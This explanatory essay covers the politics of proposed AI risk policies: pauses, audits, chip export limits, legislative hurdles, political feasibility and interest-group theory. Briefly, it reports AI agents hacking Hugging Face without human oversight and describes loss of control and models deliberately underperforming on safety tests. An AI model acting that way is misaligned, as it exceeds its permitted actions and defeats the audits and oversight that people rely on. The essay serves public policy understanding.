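# The Politics of Proposed AI Risk Policies: Pauses, Government Involvement and Limits on Bad Actors

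## The proposals, the risks they address and who decides

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, agreements and company commitments that govern how people build and use AI systems. Since 2023, much of the debate has been about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers, campaigners and heads of these companies believe future models could do as much damage as a pandemic, and some fear humanity would not survive them. They have proposed pausing development, putting governments in charge of the risks, or keeping the technology from people who would use it to do harm.

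Opponents often dismiss these proposals as naive. They may mean that no legislature would pass them, or that nobody could enforce them. Judging that criticism requires knowing what harm a given proposal would prevent, what the law would and wouldn't cover, and whose agreement it needs. Most of the leading developers are American companies, so the US government has much of the power to agree or refuse.

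### Three kinds of risk

Discussions of AI risk commonly divide it into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal and added a third kind, structural risk.

Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, in the clearest cases out of malice. For example, someone might use a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording) to disrupt an election or trick people into giving up their passwords.

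In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody intended. A self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Loss of human control belongs here too: a system takes a course of action that its operators did not choose and perhaps cannot stop. In the summer of 2026 AI agents from OpenAI (agents are AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Two members of Congress cited the attack as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without humans noticing or intervening, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

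Structural risk arises from competition and incentives, even when AI works as designed and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated it with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state feels safe as long as it could still retaliate after an enemy's first strike. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. War would then be more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen".

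Real incidents often mix the three. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed that more or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take the risk would have remained. The distinction matters for policy because a rule that punishes the last person in the chain can leave the same incentives in place for the next company.

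### Three families of proposal

A pause is a halt to training or releasing AI above a stated level, for a set time or until stated conditions are met, whereas a ban has no planned end. A pause mainly aims to prevent loss of control by giving researchers time to learn how to control powerful systems before anyone builds stronger ones. If it bound every competitor at once, it would also reduce structural risk, since nobody would fall behind by stopping. It would do little about the misuse of models that people already have. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time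 to write good legislation.

Government involvement covers a wider range of proposals, from voluntary agreements to a public power to shut a project down. It mainly addresses accidents and the incentives that produce them, because a safety rule that binds all companies removes the advantage of cutting corners. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, is towards the stronger end of this range. Under the version WLRN described, developers would undergo audits and assessments that depend on their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess them, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President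 Donald Trump in September 2026 is at the weak end, relying mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the biggest obstacle to domestic regulation of this kind tends to be regulators' lack of money and expertise.

The remaining proposals aim to prevent misuse by restricting bad actors. A bad actor is a person, group or state that others expect to use AI to do serious harm. Governments can try to deny such actors the models, knowledge or hardware they need. The best-known case is US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which also show how hard it is to agree on who the bad actors are. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A year later, members of both parties were trying to write tighter limits into the annual defence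 bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Restricting bad actors does not protect against a trusted company losing control of its own system.

Politicians combine these approaches. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, have proposed permanently banning superintelligence and pausing other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks, and no such system is known to exist. Since September 2026, however, Trump has used the word for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

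### Compute thresholds

A law that applies only to frontier AI has to tell companies which models it covers. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, and tests of finished models are open to dispute. Many laws and proposals therefore use a compute threshold, a legal line drawn at the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A common approximation is

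training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text (words or parts of words) on which the developer trains it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 3.6 × 10^25.

Whether that model counts as frontier AI depends on the jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the model would face the Act's stricter duties. It would fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's 2025 law on frontier developers. President Joe Biden had set the same threshold in his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

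Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. They can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, which a count of training operations leaves out. The FRONTIER Act uses the company's revenue and resources, which are harder to reduce through engineering, but a small firm with a dangerous model might escape regulation. Each threshold is a compromise, and companies near it have a reason to argue over where it is set.

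### The open letter of March 2023

The public debate about a pause began with a letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published it with the date 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but they set no numerical threshold.

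The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check them. The signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. Much of the letter is therefore a programme for government involvement, although people remember it as a plea for a pause. Its precedents for restraint were human cloning, the genetic modification of human embryos, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. None of these had a commercial industry of comparable size behind it, which weakens the comparison.

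The Future of Life Institute announced the letter with the backing of the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The backers' names drew attention, and Daily Maverick featured Elon Musk in its headline, *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures.

The labs did not agree to a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Developers went on to train models far beyond GPT-4. By December 2026, AP described frontier models that solve complex problems in many steps and write their own internal code. The institute kept campaigning. Its September 2025 statement, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that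 it can be done safely. Because the statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, the proposal amounts to a pause of unknown length rather than a ban.

The letter was not binding because the people who wrote it had no authority over the labs. In the United States, a compulsory pause would need an act of Congress, as would most of the other measures.

### How a US bill becomes law

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, it goes to a committee that specialises in the subject, and most bills get no further. If the committee approves the bill, it goes to a vote of the whole House of Representatives, where 218 votes are a majority if all 435 members take part. The Senate has to pass the same text before the bill goes to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) warns that the process is rarely predictable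 and that many bills do not follow the expected sequence. For example, there was an attempt to put chip restrictions into the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. To block one provision in that bill, a president would have to veto all of it.

The Senate is usually the hardest stage. Final passage takes a simple majority, but senators must first vote to end debate, which for most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. This lets 41 senators block a bill that the other 59 support, a tactic known as the filibuster. The filibuster is not in the Constitution. It grew out of an 1806 change to the Senate's rules, according to Mesa (2026) in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Most presidential nominations and certain budget bills are exempt, but strict limits on what those budget bills can contain leave little room for something like an audit requirement or a pause.

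The Senate's 60-vote rule still stood in early December 2026. A simple majority of senators could change it by setting a new precedent, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counted five approaches to reform that Democrats were weighing. Democrats disagree about these approaches, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, has refused to commit either way. A smaller package from one Democrat and one retiring Republican, which needs 67 votes, would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills through with a simple majority. That could help AI bills in particular, since several have sponsors from both parties.

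If both chambers pass a bill, the president can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced, and its sponsors have to start again. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act shows how these stages affect what goes into a bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan has been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. She could manage without him in the next House, where Democrats will have votes to spare. In the Senate she would need at least four Republicans, and losing a Republican co-author could make them harder to find. In *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, a columnist for *The New Republic* predicted that Democrats will almost never get the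 fourth Republican, because that senator would face a well-funded primary challenger from the right. But the column was about issues such as health insurance and the minimum wage, on which the parties have fought for decades, and their positions on AI are less settled. In September John Thune, who leads the Senate's Republicans, was revising an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to WLRN. However, a bill that makes companies responsible for reducing harm is a much smaller step than a pause, so Thune's work on it is weak evidence of how he would vote on one.

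### Who holds power in December 2026

Trump is president until January 2029, and he opposes broad regulation of AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected rules that would control or stifle the technology but granted that it has "some bad elements" that need careful management, IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported. He has also acted without Congress, ordering the attorney general in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January 2027, when Democrats take over, with Hakeem Jeffries in line to be speaker of the House and Schumer leading the Senate majority. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 260 House seats in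 the elections of 3 November, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Once in control, they can choose which bills reach a vote and open investigations into AI companies. To pass an AI law over Trump's veto, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted for it.

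## What "politically feasible" and "naive" mean

Critics may call a law to pause AI development infeasible, and its supporters naive, because Trump could veto it. Both words are imprecise. People call a policy infeasible when nobody could carry it out, when Congress would never vote for it, and sometimes when they think it would cost too much.

A narrower definition suits AI policy better. A policy's political feasibility is how likely a government is to adopt it, carry it out and keep it in force if supporters make a serious attempt. The condition about a serious attempt comes from philosophers, who have argued over it for almost twenty years.

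### Feasible and likely

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, suggested that an action is feasible for a person if they would have a reasonable probability of success if they tried. Brain surgery is not feasible for someone with no medical training, however hard they try. Brennan and Southwood rejected the simpler idea that a policy is feasible if it will probably happen. Their example was a father who is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter play hockey. His going is unlikely but still feasible, because nothing is stopping him and it would be easy and require little sacrifice.

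For a policy that will not come about unless somebody works for it, this means that

chance that it happens = chance that supporters try × chance of success if they try

A policy's political feasibility is the chance that it would be adopted if people seriously tried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance anyone makes a serious attempt at a pause and a 10% chance that such an attempt succeeds. The pause's feasibility is then 10%, though the chance that it happens is only 5%. The fact that few politicians are working for a pause is some evidence about whether anyone will make a serious attempt, but little evidence about whether the attempt would succeed.

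*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) turned this idea into two tests, which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes in full. Under the categorical test, an outcome is feasible for someone only if bringing it about is compatible with every hard constraint, meaning a limit that nobody can breach, such as a law of logic or nature. The comparative test ranks the remaining outcomes by how probable each is, given the soft constraints, when the people concerned try to bring it about. Soft constraints make success less likely without ruling it out, and people can sometimes remove them. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) lists the economy, political institutions, culture and other people's motivation as soft constraints.

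Few AI proposals run into a hard constraint. A law requiring developers to test a model's abilities before training it would, because there would be nothing to test. Some limits are hard only for a time. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, for example, but she could take a class. Similarly, an inspection agency with no staff cannot inspect anything yet, but it could hire people. Nearly all the obstacles in Washington are soft. A simple majority of senators could end the 60-vote rule, and presidents change their minds. People who call a pause impossible therefore usually mean that it is unlikely, and they should be willing to estimate the odds.

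The odds also depend on who is trying. Lawford-Smith points out that Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave, whereas Australia could hardly take them in, because Kim will not let them out. She counts other people's unwillingness as a constraint but never the agent's own, since otherwise people could escape an obligation by refusing to try. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) applied the same reasoning to American health care. A senator can make a reform more likely by voting for it, while a campaigner must spend time and money persuading voters and politicians. A pause is far more feasible for Trump, who could back one tomorrow, than for a campaign group such as Irreplaceable.

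Several philosophers think this approach leaves out too much. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, describes a champion swimmer with a pathological fear of jellyfish who sees someone drowning among harmless jellyfish. He would succeed if he tried, but he cannot bring himself to try, and many people would hesitate to call the rescue feasible. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that even decent people may have good reasons not to try. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure others will cooperate, a cautious person may hold back from a joint effort he wants to succeed. Wiens thinks the breakdown of international economic cooperation between the world wars was such a case. An AI company that would gladly stop if its rivals did is in a similar position.

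Southwood notes that acting together may not be feasible for a group even when it is feasible for every member to do their part. Humanity could pause AI if everyone stopped developing it, but humanity has no way of making a decision. Much of the debate is about whether the companies and governments concerned could create one.

Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, tries to resolve these disputes by arguing that people use judgements of feasibility for different purposes, and that each purpose requires a different probability. Blame depends on what would have happened if someone had tried, so the father cannot excuse himself by saying that going to the match was infeasible. When people make plans, however, they need to know what others will actually do. Carey gives the example of activists who want to abolish the death penalty in a place where voters respond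 to the cost of executions but not to appeals to human dignity. It would be irresponsible for the activists to plan as if voters cared about dignity, though they may still blame voters for not caring.

Carey's distinction would settle many disputes about AI. When a campaigner insists that Congress could pause AI if it wanted to and a lobbyist replies that it never will, they can both be right, because the campaigner is talking about responsibility and the lobbyist is making a forecast.

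Lawford-Smith distinguishes feasibility from both desirability and difficulty, so a feasible pause could still be a bad idea. A man may need all his time and money to stage his wife's favourite opera and save their marriage, but he can do it. Putting everything on black at a casino is easy, yet the chance of doubling the money is slightly less than half. A pause could likewise cost AI companies a fortune and still be feasible. A critic who opposes a pause because it would delay new medicines is arguing about desirability, and obscures that argument by calling the pause unrealistic.

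### Adoption, enforcement and durability

A policy can fail after it is adopted. Biden's executive order on AI needed no vote in Congress, but Trump could revoke it just as easily. A law is harder to undo, but may achieve little if the agency in charge lacks the money or expertise to apply it.

Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome must be durable to count as politically feasible. Wiens thinks it need not be, since a person can balance a spinning top on its point even though the slightest nudge will knock it over. Lawford-Smith replies in effect that political proposals include a length of time, so an outcome is feasible only if people can make it last that long. Her view is more useful for a pause, which is meant to give researchers time. If they need two years, a pause that collapses after a month has failed.

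The odds at each stage have to be combined, and it is easy to do this wrongly. In an imaginary example, there is a 0.1 chance of a disaster involving AI before Congress votes on a bill to pause AI training. The bill has the following chances at each stage if it has survived the one before. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Normal times | After a disaster | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
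| House | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.635 |
| Senate | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.205 |
| Signature | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.150 |

Each average gives normal times a weight of 0.9 and the disaster a weight of 0.1. For the House, that is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635. An analyst might then multiply the three averages:

0.635 × 0.205 × 0.150 ≈ 0.020

This gives the bill a chance of about 2%, which is too low. The right method is to work out the chance of passing all three stages in normal times, do the same for the disaster, and only then take the average:

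normal times: 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.009

after a disaster: 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.399

overall: 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.399 = 0.048

The answer is 4.8%, more than twice what multiplying the averages gives. A disaster would make success more likely in both chambers and with the president at the same time. Multiplying the averages leaves this out because it treats the stages as independent, as though the House could vote just after a disaster while the Senate was still in normal times.

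The error also shows up when the bill reaches the president. Once both chambers have passed it, it is more likely that a disaster has happened. In this example, that probability rises from 10% to 45%, so the chance of a signature is about 33% rather than 15%. More than four-fifths of the bill's overall chance of becoming law comes from cases in which a disaster happens.

People who multiply their hunches about each stage will therefore underestimate the chances of any bill whose obstacles could all shrink at once. Even so, the bill in the example has only a 4.8% chance of adoption, and that figure depends heavily on the chance of a disaster. It would fall to 2.9% if the chance of a disaster were 5%, and rise to 8.7% if it were 20%. These figures cover only adoption. If the law then had an even chance of being properly enforced, and an even chance of lasting long enough after that, the 4.8%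 would shrink to 1.2%. The calculation also assumes how much a disaster would move politicians, which has to be checked against historical evidence.

### Four ways to be naive

To be naive is to misjudge how politics works. A campaigner who gives a pause a 5% chance and thinks it worth the effort may have made no mistake, so pursuing an unlikely policy is not naive in itself. People who call AI campaigners naive may have any of four misjudgements in mind.

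The simplest sense concerns votes. A supporter of AI regulation who thought the Democrats' victory in November 2026 had secured a law would be naive in this sense, because Trump can still veto it. Judging feasibility in this sense means counting the veto players (the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change policy) and checking what they have said and how they have voted. A large majority may not be enough if one of them doesn't agree. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on AI safety.

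A proposal can have the votes to pass and still rest on a mistake about enforcement. Whether it could be enforced is partly a technical question. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that governments could enforce a limit by tracking the specialised chips needed to train the largest models, because so few companies make them. It says that ASML builds the lithography machines, TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips and Nvidia designs them, though this overstates Nvidia's role, since Google designs its own AI chips. If the argument is right, governments could enforce a pause, but a reluctant senator would still need a reason to vote for one.

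Campaigners can also be wrong about what would pass instead. Legislatures seldom enact a proposal as drafted, and the resulting law may be a second-best version, a weakened or partial form that can pass when the intended one cannot. The best guides to what that version would contain are past bills on similar subjects and the concessions sponsors have already offered. A second-best version is often better than nothing, although some critics think a weakened pause would be worse than none.

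The remaining mistake is to misjudge the motives of the people who receive new powers. A commerce secretary might use the FRONTIER Act's power of suspension to prevent a disaster, or to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Companies might also win over the regulator and steer regulation towards the industry's interests and away from the public's, which is called regulatory capture. A reader can judge these dangers by looking at how officials have used comparable powers before, who appoints them and whether courts can overrule them.

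PauseAI suggests that companies might come to accept regulation partly because they would benefit from capturing the regulator, and then warns that a pause must stay in place until it is safe to continue. This position is weak because companies that had captured the regulator would have a good chance of controlling when the pause ends.

Proving one of these charges does not prove the others, and some are hard to reconcile. For instance, someone certain that Congress will never pass a pause has little reason to worry about how a president would abuse it.

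### Whether calling a policy infeasible helps make it so

Sceptics can misjudge feasibility as well. Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as a warning against ignoring institutions and human motivation, but he adds that misguided ideas about feasibility lead people to settle for less than they should. Carey explains that if a movement settles for a modest reform because of pessimistic forecasts, that reform may put a better one out of reach. For example, a law that left safety checks to auditors chosen by the companies would create a profession with an interest in keeping that arrangement.

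Some campaigners go further and argue that experts who call a pause infeasible are helping to make it so. Their argument relies on the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme to the public. Joseph Overton, who worked at a think tank in Michigan, argued that politicians mostly stay inside the window, and that it moves when people outside government change what the public finds acceptable.

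In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy and Gabe, who want to stop progress towards AI with general human abilities, reported the reasons people working on AI safety had given for not publicly calling for the same thing. Many privately thought progress should stop but considered this infeasible. They expected to lose influence if they asked for it, so in public they supported something milder and avoided outright lies. Leahy and Gabe still called this lying, and also thought it was bad strategy. They argued that politicians who hear only the milder demand conclude that few experts want a halt, which gives the next expert even more reason to keep quiet. In their view, people who feel constrained by the Overton window, the range of views considered politically acceptable, are themselves creating that constraint.

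An expert who speaks up alone will probably achieve little, so the silence of the others is a soft constraint on each expert. It need not constrain them as a group, since they could end it by speaking together. An expert may be right that a lone protest would fail and still be wrong to infer that a halt is infeasible. Leahy and Gabe therefore wanted a coordinated campaign, starting with a press release from two leading organisations in the field and spreading to safety staff and then the heads of the AI companies.

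But this would work only if the silent experts wanted a halt. A commenter asked whether most people at those organisations did, and suggested that some were silent because they disagreed. Leahy and Gabe's only evidence was private conversations, which their readers could not check. Even a successful campaign to get experts to speak openly would remove only the obstacles that consist of beliefs about what other people think. It would not give an agency inspectors, and it might not persuade a president who has already heard and rejected the case for restraint.

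Other commenters objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour might campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. This is honest as long as the person does not conceal the preference for $20. The comparison seems fair, and it suggests that AI experts can honestly support audits because audits could pass, as long as they say they would prefer a pause.

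An adviser who openly asks for a halt to AI development may still lose credibility with congressional staff on other policies, such as audits. A commenter who works in animal advocacy thought that other social movements would have achieved nothing if they had refused to compromise or to start from people's existing views. PauseAI, however, expects its demands to make moderate proposals look more reasonable, which is known as the radical flank effect.

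Leahy and Gabe's experience fits PauseAI's prediction, but it didn't help them. Companies had begun to adopt responsible scaling policies, promises to add precautions as their models become more capable. According to Leahy and Gabe, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. The research group ARC presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The demand for a halt may have made these promises more attractive without bringing a halt any closer.

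Nobody in this exchange measured how much credibility people lose by making a radical demand, or how much the demand helps moderates. Both effects probably depend on who makes it. A protest group has little access to lose and a Senate adviser has a lot, so it may make sense for the group to demand a pause while the adviser works on a bill.

PauseAI also uses history to support its claim that pessimism is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its examples include the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and restrictions on human cloning. The United Nations called for a ban on human cloning in 2005 without a binding treaty, some 60 countries have since adopted full or partial bans, and there is no verified case of a cloned person. These precedents show that governments sometimes restrain a technology. They are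 weaker evidence about the odds for AI, because manufacturers had substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals and few companies stood to make money from cloning people. PauseAI also claims that a pause would threaten few companies able to lobby against it, which is hard to believe because the pause would affect OpenAI, Google and their suppliers.

The window has nevertheless moved. Three years after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Campaigning may have contributed to this shift, but more capable AI systems and the Hugging Face attack may have contributed as much, so it is hard to tell how much the campaigning achieved by itself.

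PauseAI's last argument is that people should try even if they think success is improbable, unless they have a better strategy. Suppose a campaigner can work on either the imaginary pause bill, with its 4.8% chance, or an audit bill with a 40% chance, which is also an invented number. If her work would raise each bill's chance in the same proportion, she should choose the pause bill only if it would do more than eight times as much good. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could easily think it would. The comparison changes if campaigning for a pause also makes the audit bill more likely to pass, as PauseAI expects, or less likely, as its critics fear.

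## What the study of interests and power adds to an engineering assessment

A campaigner choosing between a pause and an audit bill needs to understand the politics of each, as well as which would make AI safer. Suppose Congress is considering a rule requiring an outside auditor to test, before release, whether each frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer would assume everyone applied the rule and ask how often the test would miss a dangerous model, how long it would take, and whether a developer could train a model to do badly on it deliberately. A political scientist would ask who would apply the rule, who would pay for it, and how the people paying would respond.

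The answers multiply. Say the test catches 90% of dangerous models (all the numbers in this example are invented). Companies keep half of their dangerous models away from the auditor by using them internally and never releasing them, and the agency blocks only 60% of the models that fail. The rule then stops

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27%

of dangerous models. A better test that caught 99% would raise this to about 30%, but getting companies to submit every model would double it to 54%. Someone who looked only at the engineering would spend the money on the wrong problem.

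### Who has a reason to fight a rule

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. Imagine that the audit rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and spare 100 million households harm worth $20 each on average. The benefits come to $2 billion and the costs to $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose that $10 million of lobbying would cut its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. To one company, that is worth

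0.10 × $200 million = $20 million

so it would gain by paying for the whole campaign, even if the other four gave nothing.

An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $2 to each household and cost it 10 cents. But a household that keeps its 10 cents gets the same protection if the others pay, and its contribution makes no noticeable difference if they don't. This is a collective-action problem, in which each household gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Higher stakes don't remove the problem, because someone who fears that AI will kill everyone is still only one contributor among millions. Olson thought large groups could organise if they compelled members to pay or gave them something outsiders couldn't have, such as the insurance a trade union offers its members.

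Olson's theory alone predicts less regulation than there is. Congress, for example, passed strict laws on air pollution and car safety over the objections of a few large manufacturers. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained such cases in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by how a policy distributes both its costs and its benefits. The AI examples below are not his.

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | AI example |
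|---|---|---|---|
| Many people | A few | Client | Tax breaks for data centres |
| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial | Compulsory audits of frontier developers |
| A few | A few | Interest-group | Payments from AI companies to publishers for their text |
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian | Safety research paid for out of general taxation |

Audits are in the difficult position that Olson described. Wilson thought such a policy could still pass if a skilled advocate, whom he called an "entrepreneur", used a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put opponents on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. A pause is harder to classify because its supporters see a few companies bearing the cost of protecting everybody, while its opponents see millions of people losing better medicine and cheaper services. Much of the argument over a pause is about which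 row of the table it belongs in.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies sometimes support regulation. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the classic explanation in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted a day without legal competition. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument for the laws, and politicians could please both groups by passing them.

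The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from start-ups. His argument has some support. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and large companies are better placed to get a licence. Licensing could also easily lead to regulatory capture.

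Yandle's theory can be tested, however. If large developers want rules to burden their rivals, they should welcome a rule that they can afford to follow and smaller companies can't, but dislike one that applies only to themselves. So we can't learn much from a company's support for regulation in general until a bill specifies who has to comply.

### Power that needs no lobbyist

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that business would be powerful even if it never lobbied. Governments need jobs and growth, but companies decide where to invest. If a law lowers expected profits, companies invest less, even if they have no plan to punish the government. Unemployment rises and voters blame the people in office. Politicians foresee this and drop the law before anyone threatens them. A governor whose state depends on AI companies for tax revenue might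 therefore regulate them lightly even if they never lobby.

Lindblom's mechanism depends on what the investment brings. In November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). Lindblom's theory can fit these votes, even though the towns turned investment away. A finished data centre employs few people and its neighbours worry about their electricity bills, so local politicians had little reason to defy their voters. A state would have more to fear from losing a company's headquarters.

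People can also use power to keep a subject from coming to a vote. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised scholars who measured power by who won recorded decisions, because someone who can limit debate to harmless questions never has to win a vote on the dangerous ones. Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never form a grievance.

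Nobody can observe a bill that was never written, but one way around this is to compare similar places. Lukes drew on a study by Matthew Crenson of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, while Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had done little openly to stop a law in Gary because its reputation for power was enough to prevent one.

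There are hints of the same thing in AI policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. That pressure was open, but if another legislator saw it and decided not to write a bill, the decision would leave no trace. The pressure did not silence Fiefia, who attacked the AI industry's money in his campaign for the state Senate, won his race and planned to continue working on AI policy.

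### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 is a real bill on which to test these tools. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. Supporters thought this was modest because courts can already hold careless companies liable.

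OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so moving away would not exempt a company. Meta, which let the public download and modify some of its models, feared being held responsible for what other people did with them.

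Olson's theory explains this opposition, but Yandle's does not. The bill left small companies alone and put its costs on the largest developers, most of which fought it. But Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company, xAI. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

But Olson's theory does not explain why so many people whom the bill would not have covered also opposed it. Investors in start-ups feared that later amendments would catch smaller companies. Some academics who use models that large companies give away feared that the companies would stop releasing them. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Some represented districts with many technology workers, but they also raised technical objections, such as the lack of established methods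 for testing models.

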